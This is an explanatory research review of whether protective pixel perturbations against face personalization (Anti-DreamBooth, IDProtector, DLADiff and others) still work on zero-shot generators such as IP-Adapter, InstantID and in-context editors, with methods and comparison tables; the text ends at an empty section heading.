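# Do protective image perturbations still work against zero-shot personalization models?

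## How a photo becomes a new picture of a person, and how a perturbation is meant to stop it

A protective perturbation, which some researchers call a cloak, is a small, nearly invisible change to the pixels of a photo. The photo's owner makes the change before posting so that AI models will do badly with the photo later. The main worry is that a stranger can copy a portrait from social media, give it to an image generator and get new pictures of the same person in places they have never been or doing things they have never done. Some of those pictures are nonconsensual intimate images, which are sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent.

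Personalization means making an image generator produce new pictures of a particular person. Researchers designed most existing perturbations when this usually meant fine-tuning, which is further training of the generator on several photos of the person. Newer zero-shot personalization systems need as little as one photo and don't change the generator's weights (the numbers that training sets). Whether the perturbations also protect against zero-shot systems depends on what each kind of system takes from the photo.

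### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of the generators covered here are diffusion models or close relatives. To train one, engineers mix random noise into a real, captioned image and have a network guess the noise from the mixture and the caption. They repeat this over a huge collection of images and at every noise level, from light grain to pure static. The noisy image at step $t$ is $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the mix. The training error is $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2$, the squared distance between the true noise and the network's guess given the caption $c$.

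To generate a picture, the program starts from pure static, has the network predict the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats until a clean picture is left. The face generator in *Training for Identity, Inference for Controllability* (Pang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took 30 rounds of this.

The autoencoder is a pair of networks that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers and turns such a grid back into pixels. The model removes noise from the compressed version because that takes much less computation. A caption usually steers the picture through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the caption into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. For each patch of the unfinished picture, the network computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector for each word, and blends in the words' value vectors in proportion to the match: $\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})\,V$,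 where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The formula works just as well with key and value vectors computed from a face.

### Three routes from a photo to a likeness

The oldest of the three routes is fine-tuning. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) started with three to five photos of a subject and captioned each with the same rare, meaningless word plus the name of the category (say, "dog"). They continued the generator's training on those photos until the rare word stood for that particular dog. Letting every layer of the network change gave the closest likenesses. Training on so few pictures can weaken the model's ability to generate other dogs, so they also mixed in about 1,000 pictures of ordinary dogs that the model had generated beforehand. The process took around 1,000 training steps, or five minutes on one data-centre chip.

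Their test subjects were objects and pets, but the method soon spread to people. *PhotoMaker* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes commercial and hobbyist applications built on it that use dozens of photos and take 10 to 30 minutes per person. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a lighter variant that trains a small set of new weights inserted into the model, but it too needs a new training run for each person. In both cases, the photos affect the output only through training, so the attacker no longer needs them afterward.

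The second route replaces that training with an identity encoder, a fixed network that turns a face photo into a list of numbers the generator can use. *IP-Adapter* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) passes a single image through CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and converts the result into four vectors the same size as the word vectors. It adds a second cross-attention layer next to each existing one, so the picture in progress draws on the text and the photo separately. The new layer reuses the old one's query vectors but takes its keys and values from the photo. The network multiplies the new layer's output by a chosen number, which sets how much the photo counts, and adds it to the text layer's output.

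The added parts have about 22 million weights, which the developers train once on general image-caption pairs. No weights change for a new person.

CLIP captures composition, style and colour better than the details that distinguish one face from another, so *InstantID* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with a face-recognition network, software that decides whether two photos show the same person. InstantID also gives the positions of five facial points (eyes, nose, two for the mouth) to a second added network. It needs only one photo, and extracts the facial features in a single pass. PhotoMaker takes any number of photos. It encodes each one with a partly retrained CLIP, fuses each result with the vector for the word "man" or "woman" in the prompt, and replaces that word with the full set of fused vectors. With four photos, it needed about 10 seconds per picture, roughly 130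 times faster than DreamBooth according to Li and colleagues.

All of these systems use an encoder to reduce the face to a small set of numbers, which are the generator's only source of information about that face. *IDProtector* (Song, Yang et al., 2024) sorts nine such methods by encoder. Every one relies on CLIP, on ArcFace (a widely used face-recognition network) or on both, though not always on the same version. This helps a defender, who has only a few networks to fool.

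In-context editors are the third route, and they have no such bottleneck. They take in the photo and an instruction together and draw on the photo through attention while generating the new picture. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes one built by the German company Black Forest Labs. Its autoencoder compresses the photo into a sequence of tokens (short vectors, each standing for a small patch), which the editor appends to the tokens of the new picture. Position labels distinguish the two sets. Attention runs over the whole sequence, so any patch of the new picture can draw on any patch of the photo, including clothes and background. The developers trained the model in advance on millions of image pairs with instructions, so it needs no further training for a new person. From one photo, it produces an edited picture of about a megapixel in three to five seconds.

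Alibaba's Qwen-Image, whose editing version is Qwen-Image-Edit, encodes the photo twice. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) extracts the scene's content and meaning, the autoencoder extracts its detailed appearance, and both results go to the generator. Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 model also pairs a vision-language model with its generator, and accepts up to ten reference images at once (*FLUX.2*, 2025). No weights change here either. Two channels make the defender's job harder, because a perturbation that disrupts one may leave the other working.

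### What the owner changes, and by how much

Protective perturbations exploit a known weakness of neural networks, which respond to faint patterns that people do not notice. Researchers first studied such patterns as a way to attack image classifiers. Defenders later adopted them, including the makers of Glaze, a tool that protects artists' styles from imitation. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the defender's aim as two conditions. The altered image must stay close enough to the original that people can still use it, and the unwanted system must fail to produce the result its operator wants, even after the operator has processed the image.

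Researchers usually measure "small distance" by the perturbation budget, which is the most any pixel value may change. A digital photo stores each pixel as three colour values (red, green and blue) between 0 and 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8. A value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Song and colleagues allowed 9/255 in their tests.

A small perturbation can have a large effect because the budget limits how far each colour value can move, but not how many values can move. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose the defender wants to lower a score that changes linearly with each value, with a slope of 0.0002 in one direction or the other when colours run from 0 to 1. Moving one value by the full 8/255 shifts the score by about six millionths. Moving all of them, each in the direction that lowers the score, shifts it by about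 0.94. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the score by about 0.002, because its effects mostly cancel out. Real networks are not linear, so the numbers are only illustrative, but this is why defenders compute a perturbation instead of adding random noise.

The standard way to compute one is projected gradient descent, which repeats three steps:

1. Score the image. Run the current version through a model and measure how well the unwanted use would work, for example how closely the encoder's output still matches its output for the original photo.
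2. Nudge the pixels. Work out, for every colour value, whether raising or lowering it would make the score worse for the attacker, and move each value a small fixed amount that way.
3. Clip to the budget. Pull back any value that has strayed too far. With a budget of 8/255, a value that began at 120 and has reached 130 goes back to 128.

Each update is $x_{k+1} = \text{clip}\left(x_k - \eta \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla L(x_k))\right)$, where $L$ is the score, $\nabla L$ is its slope with respect to each value, and $\eta$ is the size of the nudge. Song and colleagues note that this takes several minutes per image, which makes it hard to protect a whole album.

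Defences differ most in the score used in the first step, and adapting a perturbation to another kind of model mostly means choosing a different score. AdvDM, an early defence against fine-tuning, raised the generator's training error to disrupt learning from the photo. Against an identity encoder, the natural score is the similarity between the encoder's outputs for the original and perturbed photos. Against an in-context editor, a defender might target the attention between the photo and the new picture, or the vision-language model's output.

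Checking whether the defence worked takes a number too, and the most common one is the identity score, ISM for short (identity score matching). A face-recognition network turns the real face and the face in the generated picture into two vectors, and the identity score is the cosine similarity between them, which measures how far they point the same way:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

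Face vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show how the similarity score works. Suppose the real face is $(3, 4)$ and the generated one is $(4, 3)$. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 12 + 12 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so we divide by 5 × 5 = 25 and get 0.96, a near match. If the generated face were $(-4, 3)$, the sum would be −12 + 12 = 0, and the score would also be 0. Length doesn't affect the score, so $(6, 8)$ scores a perfect 1 against $(3, 4)$.

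A lower score means better protection by this measure, though researchers disagree about whether it means that the person is safe. Even edits of unprotected photos score below 1. *NullEdit* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that edits of unprotected celebrity portraits had an average identity score of 0.455 with the in-context editor Step1X-Edit and 0.556 with Qwen-Image-Edit. A score of 0.4 for a protected photo therefore shows much less protection than its distance from 1 suggests. The score can be computed only when the software finds a face, so Song and colleagues also report how often it does.

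### The owner acts once, the attacker later

In Song and colleagues' scenario, Alice adds a perturbation to portraits before posting them, and Bob runs one of them through any generator he likes, open or proprietary. Alice doesn't know which generator he will use, so she computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, a stand-in for Bob's, and hopes it transfers, meaning that it also affects models it was not computed against.

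Timing hurts Alice more than guesswork does. As Zhang and colleagues put it, the owner controls the image only until release and the adversary controls everything afterward. Alice cannot recompute the perturbation on copies that other people have already saved, while Bob can wait for a better model. He can also try purification, which is processing the image to remove the perturbation while keeping what it shows. If he knows or suspects that the photo is protected, he can design his method around that, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Zhang and colleagues found that most tests of protection involve attackers who adapt weakly or not at all.

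Suppose Alice protected a portrait in early 2024 against the image generators available then. By December 2026, Bob can use models she could not have tested against. In October, Black Forest Labs released an editor that takes up to ten reference images and whose weights anyone can download (*FLUX 3 Image Klein*, 2026). Seven weeks later, it released a hosted model that, by the company's figures, edits a one-megapixel picture in about three seconds (*Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image*, 2026).

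People who accept all of this still disagree about what it means for Alice. Some hold that the older perturbations are obsolete because they work by spoiling a training run that no longer takes place. Huang and colleagues make this argument about in-context editors. Song and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues with their own method, expect perturbations to still work if they target what the newer systems compute. A more pessimistic view is that no perturbation lasts once an image is public, because every later model and removal method can be tried on the same file. Others would rely on the law and on providers, through penalties for making and sharing such images and through measures like the filtering and adversarial training that Batifol and colleagues used to keep FLUX.1 Kontext from generating nonconsensual intimate images.

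## Perturbations built against fine-tuning, tested on zero-shot models

Some argue that the older perturbations are obsolete, since they were designed to disrupt fine-tuning and zero-shot personalization doesn't use it. The strength of this argument depends on what the perturbations do to fine-tuning. Anti-DreamBooth is the best example to examine because many later researchers built on it or compared their methods with it.

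### How Anti-DreamBooth ruins a training run

Le, Phung and colleagues, in *Anti-DreamBooth* (2023), assumed an attacker who collects a handful of someone's posted photos and runs DreamBooth on them. The awkward part is that the model they wanted to break doesn't exist when the owner computes the perturbation. The attacker creates it later, by training on the perturbed photos. Written out, the defender's problem is

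$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta} L(\theta^*, x) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{DB}(\theta, x+\delta)$$

Here $x$ is the original photo, $\delta$ is the perturbation (which must stay within the budget), $\theta$ denotes the generator's weights, $L$ is the usual noise-prediction error, and $L_{DB}$ is DreamBooth's version of that error. In the right-hand part, the attacker finds weights that fit the protected photos. In the left-hand part, the defender picks the perturbation that makes those weights perform as badly as possible on the real face.

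Solving this exactly would take a full training run for every candidate perturbation, so Le and colleagues approximated it. Their simpler method trains one surrogate model on clean photos of the person and computes the perturbation against that. But the attacker's model will have trained on perturbed photos, so a surrogate that has seen only clean ones may be a poor stand-in. Their main method therefore alternates between training and perturbing:

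1. Copy the current surrogate, and train the copy briefly on a few clean photos that the owner has kept private.
2. Use the copy to update the perturbation by projected gradient descent, moving the pixels of the photos in whatever direction raises the copy's noise-guessing error.
3. Train the surrogate itself briefly on the newly perturbed photos, as the attacker would, and return to step 1.

Each update measures the error at one randomly chosen noise level, because generating a whole picture takes too many random steps to trace a pixel's effect from start to finish. The loop takes about five minutes on a data-centre chip and produces a perturbation that works against a model that has already trained on it.

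This spoils the result because DreamBooth trains for hundreds of steps on very few photos, so the model fits whatever those photos contain, including the perturbation. The rare word meant to represent the person also comes to represent a pattern that the model handles badly, and the damage carries over into new pictures. *DLADiff* (Jia, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes this as overfitting that sends the training in the wrong direction and leaves blocky artefacts.

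Le and colleagues tested 50 people from each of two face datasets, protecting four photos per person. On VGGFace2, the identity score fell from 0.63 to 0.33, and the share of generated pictures in which software could find no face rose from 7% to 63%. On CelebA-HQ, the identity score fell from 0.68 to 0.50. They also showed 40 people sets of six generated pictures. On average, the viewers judged that 3.70 of the six showed the right person when the photos were clean, and 1.16 when they were protected. By these numbers, the alternation itself added little, because the simpler method tied with it on VGGFace2's identity score and did slightly better on CelebA-HQ.

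In a side experiment, they kept the number of training photos at four and swapped some protected ones for clean ones. The score was 0.43 with one clean photo, 0.53 with two, and 0.61 with three, which is almost the same as with no protection. A DreamBooth attacker gains a lot from every clean photo. A zero-shot attacker needs only one, so a single unprotected picture from an old account can be enough, however good the perturbation on all the others.

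### The variants, and how well they work against fine-tuning

AdvDM came out slightly earlier, in *Adversarial Example Does Good* (2023), and is simpler. Without training a surrogate, it alters the photo to raise the generator's noise-prediction error, averaged over randomly drawn noise levels. Mist adds a second objective, which pushes the compressed version of the photo toward that of an unrelated target image. *SimAC* (2023) builds on Anti-DreamBooth by searching for the noise levels at which changing the pixels has the most effect, and it also disturbs the network's internal features. During normal DreamBooth training, the rare word's cross-attention settles on the eyes, nose and mouth, and DisDiff tries to erase that link.

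Ye, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*, ran eight defences through the same DreamBooth pipeline: AdvDM, Mist, SimAC, both Anti-DreamBooth methods, MetaCloak, PhotoGuard and SDS. They used photos of 50 people and perturbation budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. All eight defences made the output worse. FID, which measures the distance between the generated pictures and the real ones as a group, was 200 for clean photos and between 329 and 381 for protected ones, averaged over budgets. SimAC did the most damage at 4/255, and MetaCloak did the most on most measures at 16/255, but results varied a lot from person to person.

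They measured only picture quality, not identity, and a blotchy picture can still be recognisably someone. Jia and colleagues measured identity by training DreamBooth on photos protected by each defence at a budget of 7/255, then comparing the generated faces with the real ones. Lower scores mean better protection. On CelebA-HQ the identity score was 0.580 without protection, 0.516 with Mist, 0.452 with Anti-DreamBooth and 0.241 with DisDiff. On VGGFace2 the order reversed, with Mist best at 0.268 and DisDiff worst of the three at 0.362, against 0.521 without protection. DisDiff's large effect on CelebA-HQ also shrank when the attacker's prompt was worded differently from the one the defence had assumed (0.322, against 0.364 without protection).

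So perturbations do protect against fine-tuning, but unevenly, and the protection depends on guessing how the attacker will train. The *SimAC* paper reports weaker protection when the attacker switches from DreamBooth to LoRA or another fine-tuning method. Song, Lou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Anti-Reference* that Anti-DreamBooth and SimAC weaken badly when the attacker trains DreamBooth in a common way that the designers of those defenses had not planned for. Their table shows less weakening for SimAC than their text suggests, since it still cut the identity score from 0.287 to 0.051 under that kind of training.

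### What a fixed encoder does with the photo

These defences perturb a photo so that a model fine-tuned on it learns to associate a rare word with the wrong thing. A zero-shot system built on an identity encoder skips fine-tuning. Its weights don't change and it doesn't use a rare word, so the perturbation can't work this way.

Jia and colleagues explain that defending against fine-tuning means making a photo *unlearnable*, so that a model can't learn properly from it, while defending against a fixed encoder means making an *adversarial example*, a photo that the encoder misreads as soon as it is input. Zhang and colleagues' survey similarly sorts defences by whether they were tested against misuse that trains on the protected photos or misuse that leaves the generator's weights fixed.

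An unlearnable photo could also be an adversarial example, but there is reason to expect little overlap. A perturbation is strong because its many tiny changes all push one particular network in the same direction. Anti-DreamBooth chooses these changes to act on the generator's noise-prediction network, so their effect on an encoder with different weights and a different job should be much closer to that of random noise.

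The DLADiff tests best support this argument. Jia and colleagues tested the four defences they had used against DreamBooth (the fourth is Anti-Diffusion) on two zero-shot systems, IP-Adapter FaceID and InstantID. Both systems use ArcFace, in different versions, and both received faces aligned by software and shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels. The researchers recorded two scores, one comparing the encoder's outputs for the protected and original photos, and the other the usual identity score of the generated face.

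On CelebA-HQ, photos protected with DisDiff scored 0.951 against the originals in IP-Adapter FaceID's encoder and 0.960 in InstantID's. The generated faces scored 0.405 with IP-Adapter FaceID and 0.606 with InstantID. DisDiff more than halved DreamBooth's score on the same collection.

Unfortunately, the zero-shot table has no row for unprotected photos, so nobody can read off how much of the 0.405 or 0.606 the defence took away, if anything. It's still possible to infer a good deal:

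- The score between protected and original photos needs no such row, because an unchanged photo scores exactly 1. At 0.95 or higher, the encoder hands the generator almost the same face as before.
- The four defences work in different ways and did very differently against DreamBooth, from 0.241 to 0.516. Against IP-Adapter FaceID they all landed between 0.405 and 0.412, and against InstantID between 0.606 and 0.615. The simplest explanation is that all four sit at or near the unprotected level.
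- The scores can move. A second perturbation that Jia and colleagues aimed at the encoders brought the generated faces down to about 0.04 and 0.05.

All four could still share a small loss, but a large one would be hard to reconcile with encoder outputs that barely changed.

### Why other tests find partial protection

The best evidence on the other side comes from *No Way To Steal My Face*, although Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) also think the older defences fail. They compared their own method, IDGuardian, with several older ones on seven personalization systems, and included unprotected photos. On IP-Adapter, Anti-DreamBooth lowered the identity score from 0.382 to 0.307, and AdvDM lowered it to 0.286. These are cuts of about 20% and 25%, but if the mismatch argument were right, the defences should have done almost nothing. The result is harder to dismiss because researchers proposing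 a new defence have no reason to exaggerate how well the old ones work.

Song and colleagues' *Anti-Reference* tests also include a clean baseline, so the two papers can be compared. All the scores here are identity scores, and lower means better protection.

| Test | System | No protection | Anti-DreamBooth | SimAC | AdvDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, VGGFace2, 224×224, average of three networks | DreamBooth | 0.525 | 0.433 | 0.390 | 0.337 |
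| | IP-Adapter | 0.382 | 0.307 | 0.295 | 0.286 |
| | PhotoMaker | 0.327 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.227 |
| | InfiniteID | 0.675 | 0.620 | 0.591 | 0.542 |
| Xiong and colleagues, CelebA-HQ, 512×512, ArcFace only | DreamBooth | 0.542 | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.087 |
| | IP-Adapter | 0.410 | 0.306 | 0.240 | 0.283 |
| | InfiniteID | 0.635 | 0.534 | 0.448 | 0.506 |
| Song and colleagues, *Anti-Reference* | DreamBooth | 0.287 | not tested | 0.051 | 0.077 |
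| | IP-Adapter | 0.233 | not tested | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| | Reference-only | 0.348 | not tested | 0.096 | 0.096 |

Xiong and colleagues find a partial effect where Jia and colleagues find almost none. The obvious possible explanations are differences in how the researchers scored the faces, the size of the images, the strength of the perturbations and the encoder inside the system.

The scoring is the easiest factor to rule out. Xiong and colleagues' main score averages three face-recognition networks, but they also report ArcFace alone. On ArcFace, Anti-DreamBooth cut IP-Adapter's score by 25%, from 0.337 to 0.253, a slightly larger drop than in the average.

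Image size doesn't explain it either, at least for IP-Adapter, where the cuts are as large at 512 by 512 pixels as at 224 by 224. Size may explain why, in the table, Anti-DreamBooth looks weak against DreamBooth itself on the small images and very strong on the large ones. Le and colleagues designed it for 512 by 512, so the small images probably understate its strength. The two tests also used different people, so size may not be the whole reason.

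Perturbation strength probably plays some part. Researchers often use PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) to report how visible a perturbation is, and a higher value means the photo is closer to the original. Anti-DreamBooth's protected photos had a PSNR of 34.5 decibels in Jia and colleagues' tests and 31.6 in Xiong and colleagues'. Xiong and colleagues therefore tested a noticeably stronger perturbation, with nearly twice the squared error.

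The encoder looks like the biggest factor. IP-Adapter FaceID and InstantID read the face with ArcFace, while the plain IP-Adapter and PhotoMaker in Xiong and colleagues' tests use versions of CLIP. A second paper from Jia's group, *Adapter Shield* (Jia, Miao and colleagues, 2025), lets us compare the two. It has four fine-tuning defences, two of them new here (CAAT and ACE) and the others AdvDM and a method called Pretender. With ArcFace and photos of faces, protected images scored between 0.87 and 0.96 against the originals. With CLIP and paintings, they scored between 0.72 and 0.85. For CAAT, the perturbations were about equally strong in both cases, and the score still went from 0.956 with ArcFace to 0.847 and 0.733 with the two ways of reading CLIP's output. (The paper labels the ArcFace figures as scores of generated faces, but its unprotected photos score exactly 1.0, which no generated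 face would, so they must compare encoder outputs.)

That fits what the two networks are for. CLIP records style and texture, which is what a perturbation adds to an image, while a face-recognition network has to ignore much of that to recognise someone in a bad photo. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder, because paintings and faces differ in other ways too.

Song and colleagues' results also count against the encoder explanation. In their test of the plain IP-Adapter, SimAC barely lowered the score, from 0.233 to 0.225, with perturbations about as strong as Xiong and colleagues' (a PSNR of 32.2 in both papers). But the test was small, with ten people or objects in each set, and a score of 0.233 has little room to fall. A larger test on the same photos would be needed to settle how much the older defences affect CLIP-based systems. For now, the effect seems to be between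 nothing and about 40%.

Their last row matters more for the mismatch argument, because the reference-only method needs no training and yet SimAC and AdvDM both cut its score from 0.348 to 0.096. (The SimAC and AdvDM columns agree to three decimals on four of the seven tasks in the paper, so one may be a copying error.) Reference-only has no separate encoder. It feeds the photo through the generator's own noise-prediction network and lets the new picture draw on the result through self-attention. The defences computed their perturbations on that same network. If the row is right, the absence of training is only part of the explanation, and it matters more whether the perturbation was aimed at the network that reads the photo.

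Even the favourable results don't show that the older defences work against encoder-based systems. In the 224 by 224 test, AdvDM was the most effective of them against InfiniteID, but InfiniteID still scored 0.542. DreamBooth scored 0.525 in the same test on unprotected photos. By this measure, an attacker who switched from DreamBooth on clean photos to InfiniteID on protected ones would do no worse.

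### Editing an image without tuning

Another use that involves no training, and the oldest, is editing an existing photo. An attacker adds some noise to the photo, gives the generator an instruction, and lets it remove the noise, which produces an altered version of the same picture. PhotoGuard was designed to prevent this, and AdvDM was also tested against a version of it. *Adversarial Example Does Good*, the AdvDM paper, shows one example of filling in part of an image and one of generating from a pose, and reports that the perturbation made both results unusable.

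Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* and reached a nearly opposite conclusion. They used PhotoGuard to protect photos from a set of more than 8,000, then edited the clean and protected versions with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The editing instructions were either the photos' own captions with some words swapped or captions describing something else entirely. They used two automatic scores to measure how well each result matched its instruction.

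Protection didn't stop the editing, and often seemed to help it. In 54% to 68% of cases, depending on the score and the type of caption, the edit of the protected photo matched the instruction at least as well as the edit of the clean one. For instructions to change the artistic style, the figure was 68% to 78% for photos protected with PhotoGuard and 54% to 57% for paintings protected with Mist or Glaze. The generated pictures were also not visibly degraded, according to a standard quality measure.

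They attribute this to the editor treating the perturbation as noise. This kind of editor keeps clean regions and replaces noisy ones with new content based on the instruction. A protected photo looks noisier to the model, so the editor replaces more of it and the instruction has more influence. They checked this by swapping PhotoGuard's computed pattern for plain random noise, which had the same effect.

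The results for paintings are weak evidence, since 54% is close to chance. A larger problem is that the scores compare the edited picture only with the instruction, never with the original photo. For a landscape or a painting, matching the instruction may be close enough to what an exploiter wants. For a portrait, a higher score could instead be a sign that the protection helped, because an editor that replaces more of a protected photo may also replace more of the face. PhotoGuard's designers wanted these perturbations to wreck the output. Tang and colleagues show convincingly that they don't, but didn't test whether the person in the edited picture is still recognisable.

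## Perturbations aimed at the face encoder

If the older perturbations mostly fail because they target the wrong network, the natural fix is to target the identity encoder instead. The encoder is fixed, so a perturbation that works against one version will keep working against that version. Anyone can download the popular encoders, so a defender can compute the perturbation on the same network the attacker will run. And if the encoder produces a wrong embedding, the list of numbers that represents the face, the generated face should also be wrong, whatever prompt the attacker types.

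Targeting the encoder also reduces the need to guess which generator someone will use, because ArcFace stays the same when it is plugged into a new one. A defence tied to the generator lacks this advantage. Song and colleagues, for example, built *Anti-Reference* around Stable Diffusion 1.5 and write that it cannot yet handle newer generators such as SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.

Several groups have followed this reasoning since late 2024. *FaceShield* (2024), a defence against face swapping, targets ArcFace and the image embedding that IP-Adapter uses. Four other methods (IDProtector, DLADiff, IDGuardian and Adapter Shield) defend against zero-shot personalization.

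### One sum, several encoders

All four work from versions of the same objective. The defender looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_i w_i \cos\big(E_i(x),\, E_i(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the clean photo, $E_i$ is one of the encoders, $w_i$ is that encoder's weight, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Each cosine is 1 when the encoder gives the protected photo the same embedding as the original. The sum covers several encoders because an attacker can easily switch from one system to another.

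A tiny example shows what the sum does. Suppose a photo contains a two-by-two patch of grey pixels, with the values 134 and 126 in the top row and 126 and 120 in the bottom row. Encoder A subtracts the right pixel from the left one in each row, which gives (8, 6). Encoder B subtracts the lower pixel from the upper one in each column, which also gives (8, 6). With a budget of 8, the defender could choose either of these protected versions:

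| Version | Top row | Bottom row | Encoder A | Similarity | Encoder B | Similarity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 134, 126 | 126, 120 | (8, 6) | 1 | (8, 6) | 1 | 2 |
| Aimed at A only | 126, 134 | 118, 128 | (−8, −10) | −0.97 | (8, 6) | 1 | 0.03 |
| Aimed at both | 126, 127 | 127, 128 | (−1, −1) | −0.99 | (−1, −1) | −0.99 | −1.98 |

The version aimed at A almost reverses A's embedding and has no effect on B, so an attacker whose system uses B would still get the real face. The version aimed at both changes the patch less (two pixels move by 8 and two by 1) and reverses both embeddings. The original patch gets darker toward the lower right, while this perturbed patch gets very slightly brighter. The cosine doesn't depend on length, so a faint reversed gradient counts as much as a strong one.

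Real encoders are harder to fool together. In *Adapter Shield*, Jia and colleagues tested perturbations on two versions of ArcFace. A perturbation aimed at one version lowered the average similarity on that version to 0.02, but the similarity on the other was still 0.29. Aiming at both gave an average of 0.11. Even two versions of the same network need separate terms in the sum, and each added term somewhat weakens the effect on the others.

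The defender also has to decide which of the encoder's internal values to attack. Song and colleagues, who designed IDProtector, wanted to attack every route by which face information reaches the generator, as early as possible on each route, while avoiding layers too large to work with. They rejected CLIP's last hidden layer because it holds 257 × 1,280 values (about 329,000) and the optimisation has trouble converging on it. Attacking a different CLIP layer from the one they chose substantially weakened protection only against PhotoMaker, whose identity score rose from 0.005 to 0.134. IP-Adapter's rose from 0.042 to 0.047.

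### Why face alignment matters

ArcFace never receives the photo as the owner posted it. It expects a face of 112 by 112 pixels with the eyes, nose and mouth in standard places, so a system like InstantID first runs a preparation step called face alignment:

1. A detector finds five points on the face: the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth.
2. A program finds the matrix $A$ that moves those points as close as possible to five standard positions, by minimising $\sum_j \|q_j - A p_j\|^2$, where $p_j$ are the detected points and $q_j$ the standard ones. The matrix can shift, rotate, scale and slant the picture.
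3. The program applies the matrix to the whole photo and crops out the face.

Each pixel of the crop blends neighbouring pixels in the photo, which can destroy a fine pattern. In the toy patch, the version aimed at A lowers the left pixels by 8 and raises the right ones by 8. If the crop is shifted half a pixel sideways, each new pixel averages a left one and a right one, and the changes cancel. In the version aimed at both, the changes average to −3.5 in the top row and +4.5 in the bottom row, so part of the reversed gradient survives.

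A defender can allow for this by computing the perturbation through the alignment step, so that the encoder's gradients are with respect to the original photo's pixels. A smaller problem is that the perturbation can shift the points the detector finds, so the attacker's alignment matrix differs slightly from the defender's. Song and colleagues ran into this because they calculated each photo's matrix once, before training, to save time, and the mismatch weakened the perturbation.

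To fix this, Song and colleagues added a little random noise to the matrix at every training step, with a standard deviation of 0.003. If the matrix works in pixel units, this moves a point 100 pixels from the top and left edges by roughly 0.4 pixels. Training therefore favours patterns that work across these small shifts over those that work only at one exact position. Although the noise was added only to the InstantID part of the objective, they found that it also made the protection against the other systems more resistant to ordinary image processing.

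Jia and colleagues use the same trick in DLADiff, randomly shifting the matrix while they compute the perturbation on the aligned face, then applying the reverse transformation to put the result back into the full photo.

### Predicting a perturbation in one pass

Computing a perturbation for each photo is slow, so Song and colleagues trained a network to predict one. Their method, IDProtector, shrinks a photo to 224 by 224 pixels, predicts a perturbation of that size, then stretches the perturbation to the photo's original dimensions and adds it to the photo. The network is a small vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them through attention.

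The network also receives two maps, one marking the part of the picture that face alignment will keep and the other marking the part that CLIP's cropping will keep. Without the first map, it never learned to fool ArcFace properly, and the similarity stalled at around 0.5.

Song and colleagues trained on 190,000 celebrity photos from the CelebA dataset. The objective added penalties for large changes and for exceeding the budget to the weighted sum above, which covered IP-Adapter, IP-Adapter Plus (which reads a more detailed layer of CLIP), PhotoMaker and InstantID. They tightened the budget in three stages, from about 13/255 to 10/255 to 9/255. Training took ten days on four data-centre chips.

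They then tested it on 50 new photos from CelebA and 50 from VGG Face, which was not used to train the network. The table gives ArcFace identity scores for the generated faces. In the per-photo variant, instead of using the network, they ran projected gradient descent on each photo with the same objective.

| System | CelebA, no protection | CelebA, IDProtector | CelebA, per-photo variant | VGG Face, no protection | VGG Face, IDProtector |
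|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | 0.176 | 0.060 | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.105 |
| IP-Adapter Plus | 0.240 | 0.114 | 0.072 | 0.236 | 0.138 |
| PhotoMaker | 0.265 | 0.123 | 0.094 | 0.254 | 0.126 |
| InstantID | 0.775 | 0.231 | −0.166 | 0.764 | 0.232 |

(The table leaves out the per-photo variant on VGG Face. Three of its four published scores match SimAC's to the third decimal, which looks like a copying error.)

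InstantID's score drops the most, by about 0.54 on both collections, even though InstantID had the smallest weight in the final training stage (1/14, against 9/14 for PhotoMaker). None of the five older defences in the same test lowered its score by as much as 0.1. This suggests that ArcFace is easier to fool than CLIP, at least for this network.

The three CLIP-based systems lose between 0.10 and 0.14, about half of their score or more, but their scores were already low. On CelebA, InstantID scores higher with a protected photo (0.231) than IP-Adapter does with an unprotected one (0.176), partly because plain IP-Adapter makes poor likenesses. Still, an attacker who picks the best available system keeps some of the likeness.

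With IP-Adapter, IP-Adapter Plus and InstantID, face-detection software still found a face in at least 95% of the generated pictures. The attacker usually gets a presentable portrait that looks less like the victim, whereas Anti-DreamBooth aimed to ruin the image. Song and colleagues add that some outputs don't make clear whether the person is a man or a woman.

The per-photo variant does better on every system, and on InstantID its score falls below zero, meaning that the generated face's embedding points away from the real one's. But Song and colleagues report that it takes 4,089 seconds per photo, more than an hour, while the network takes 0.17 seconds.

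### Whether a second layer gets an unfair budget

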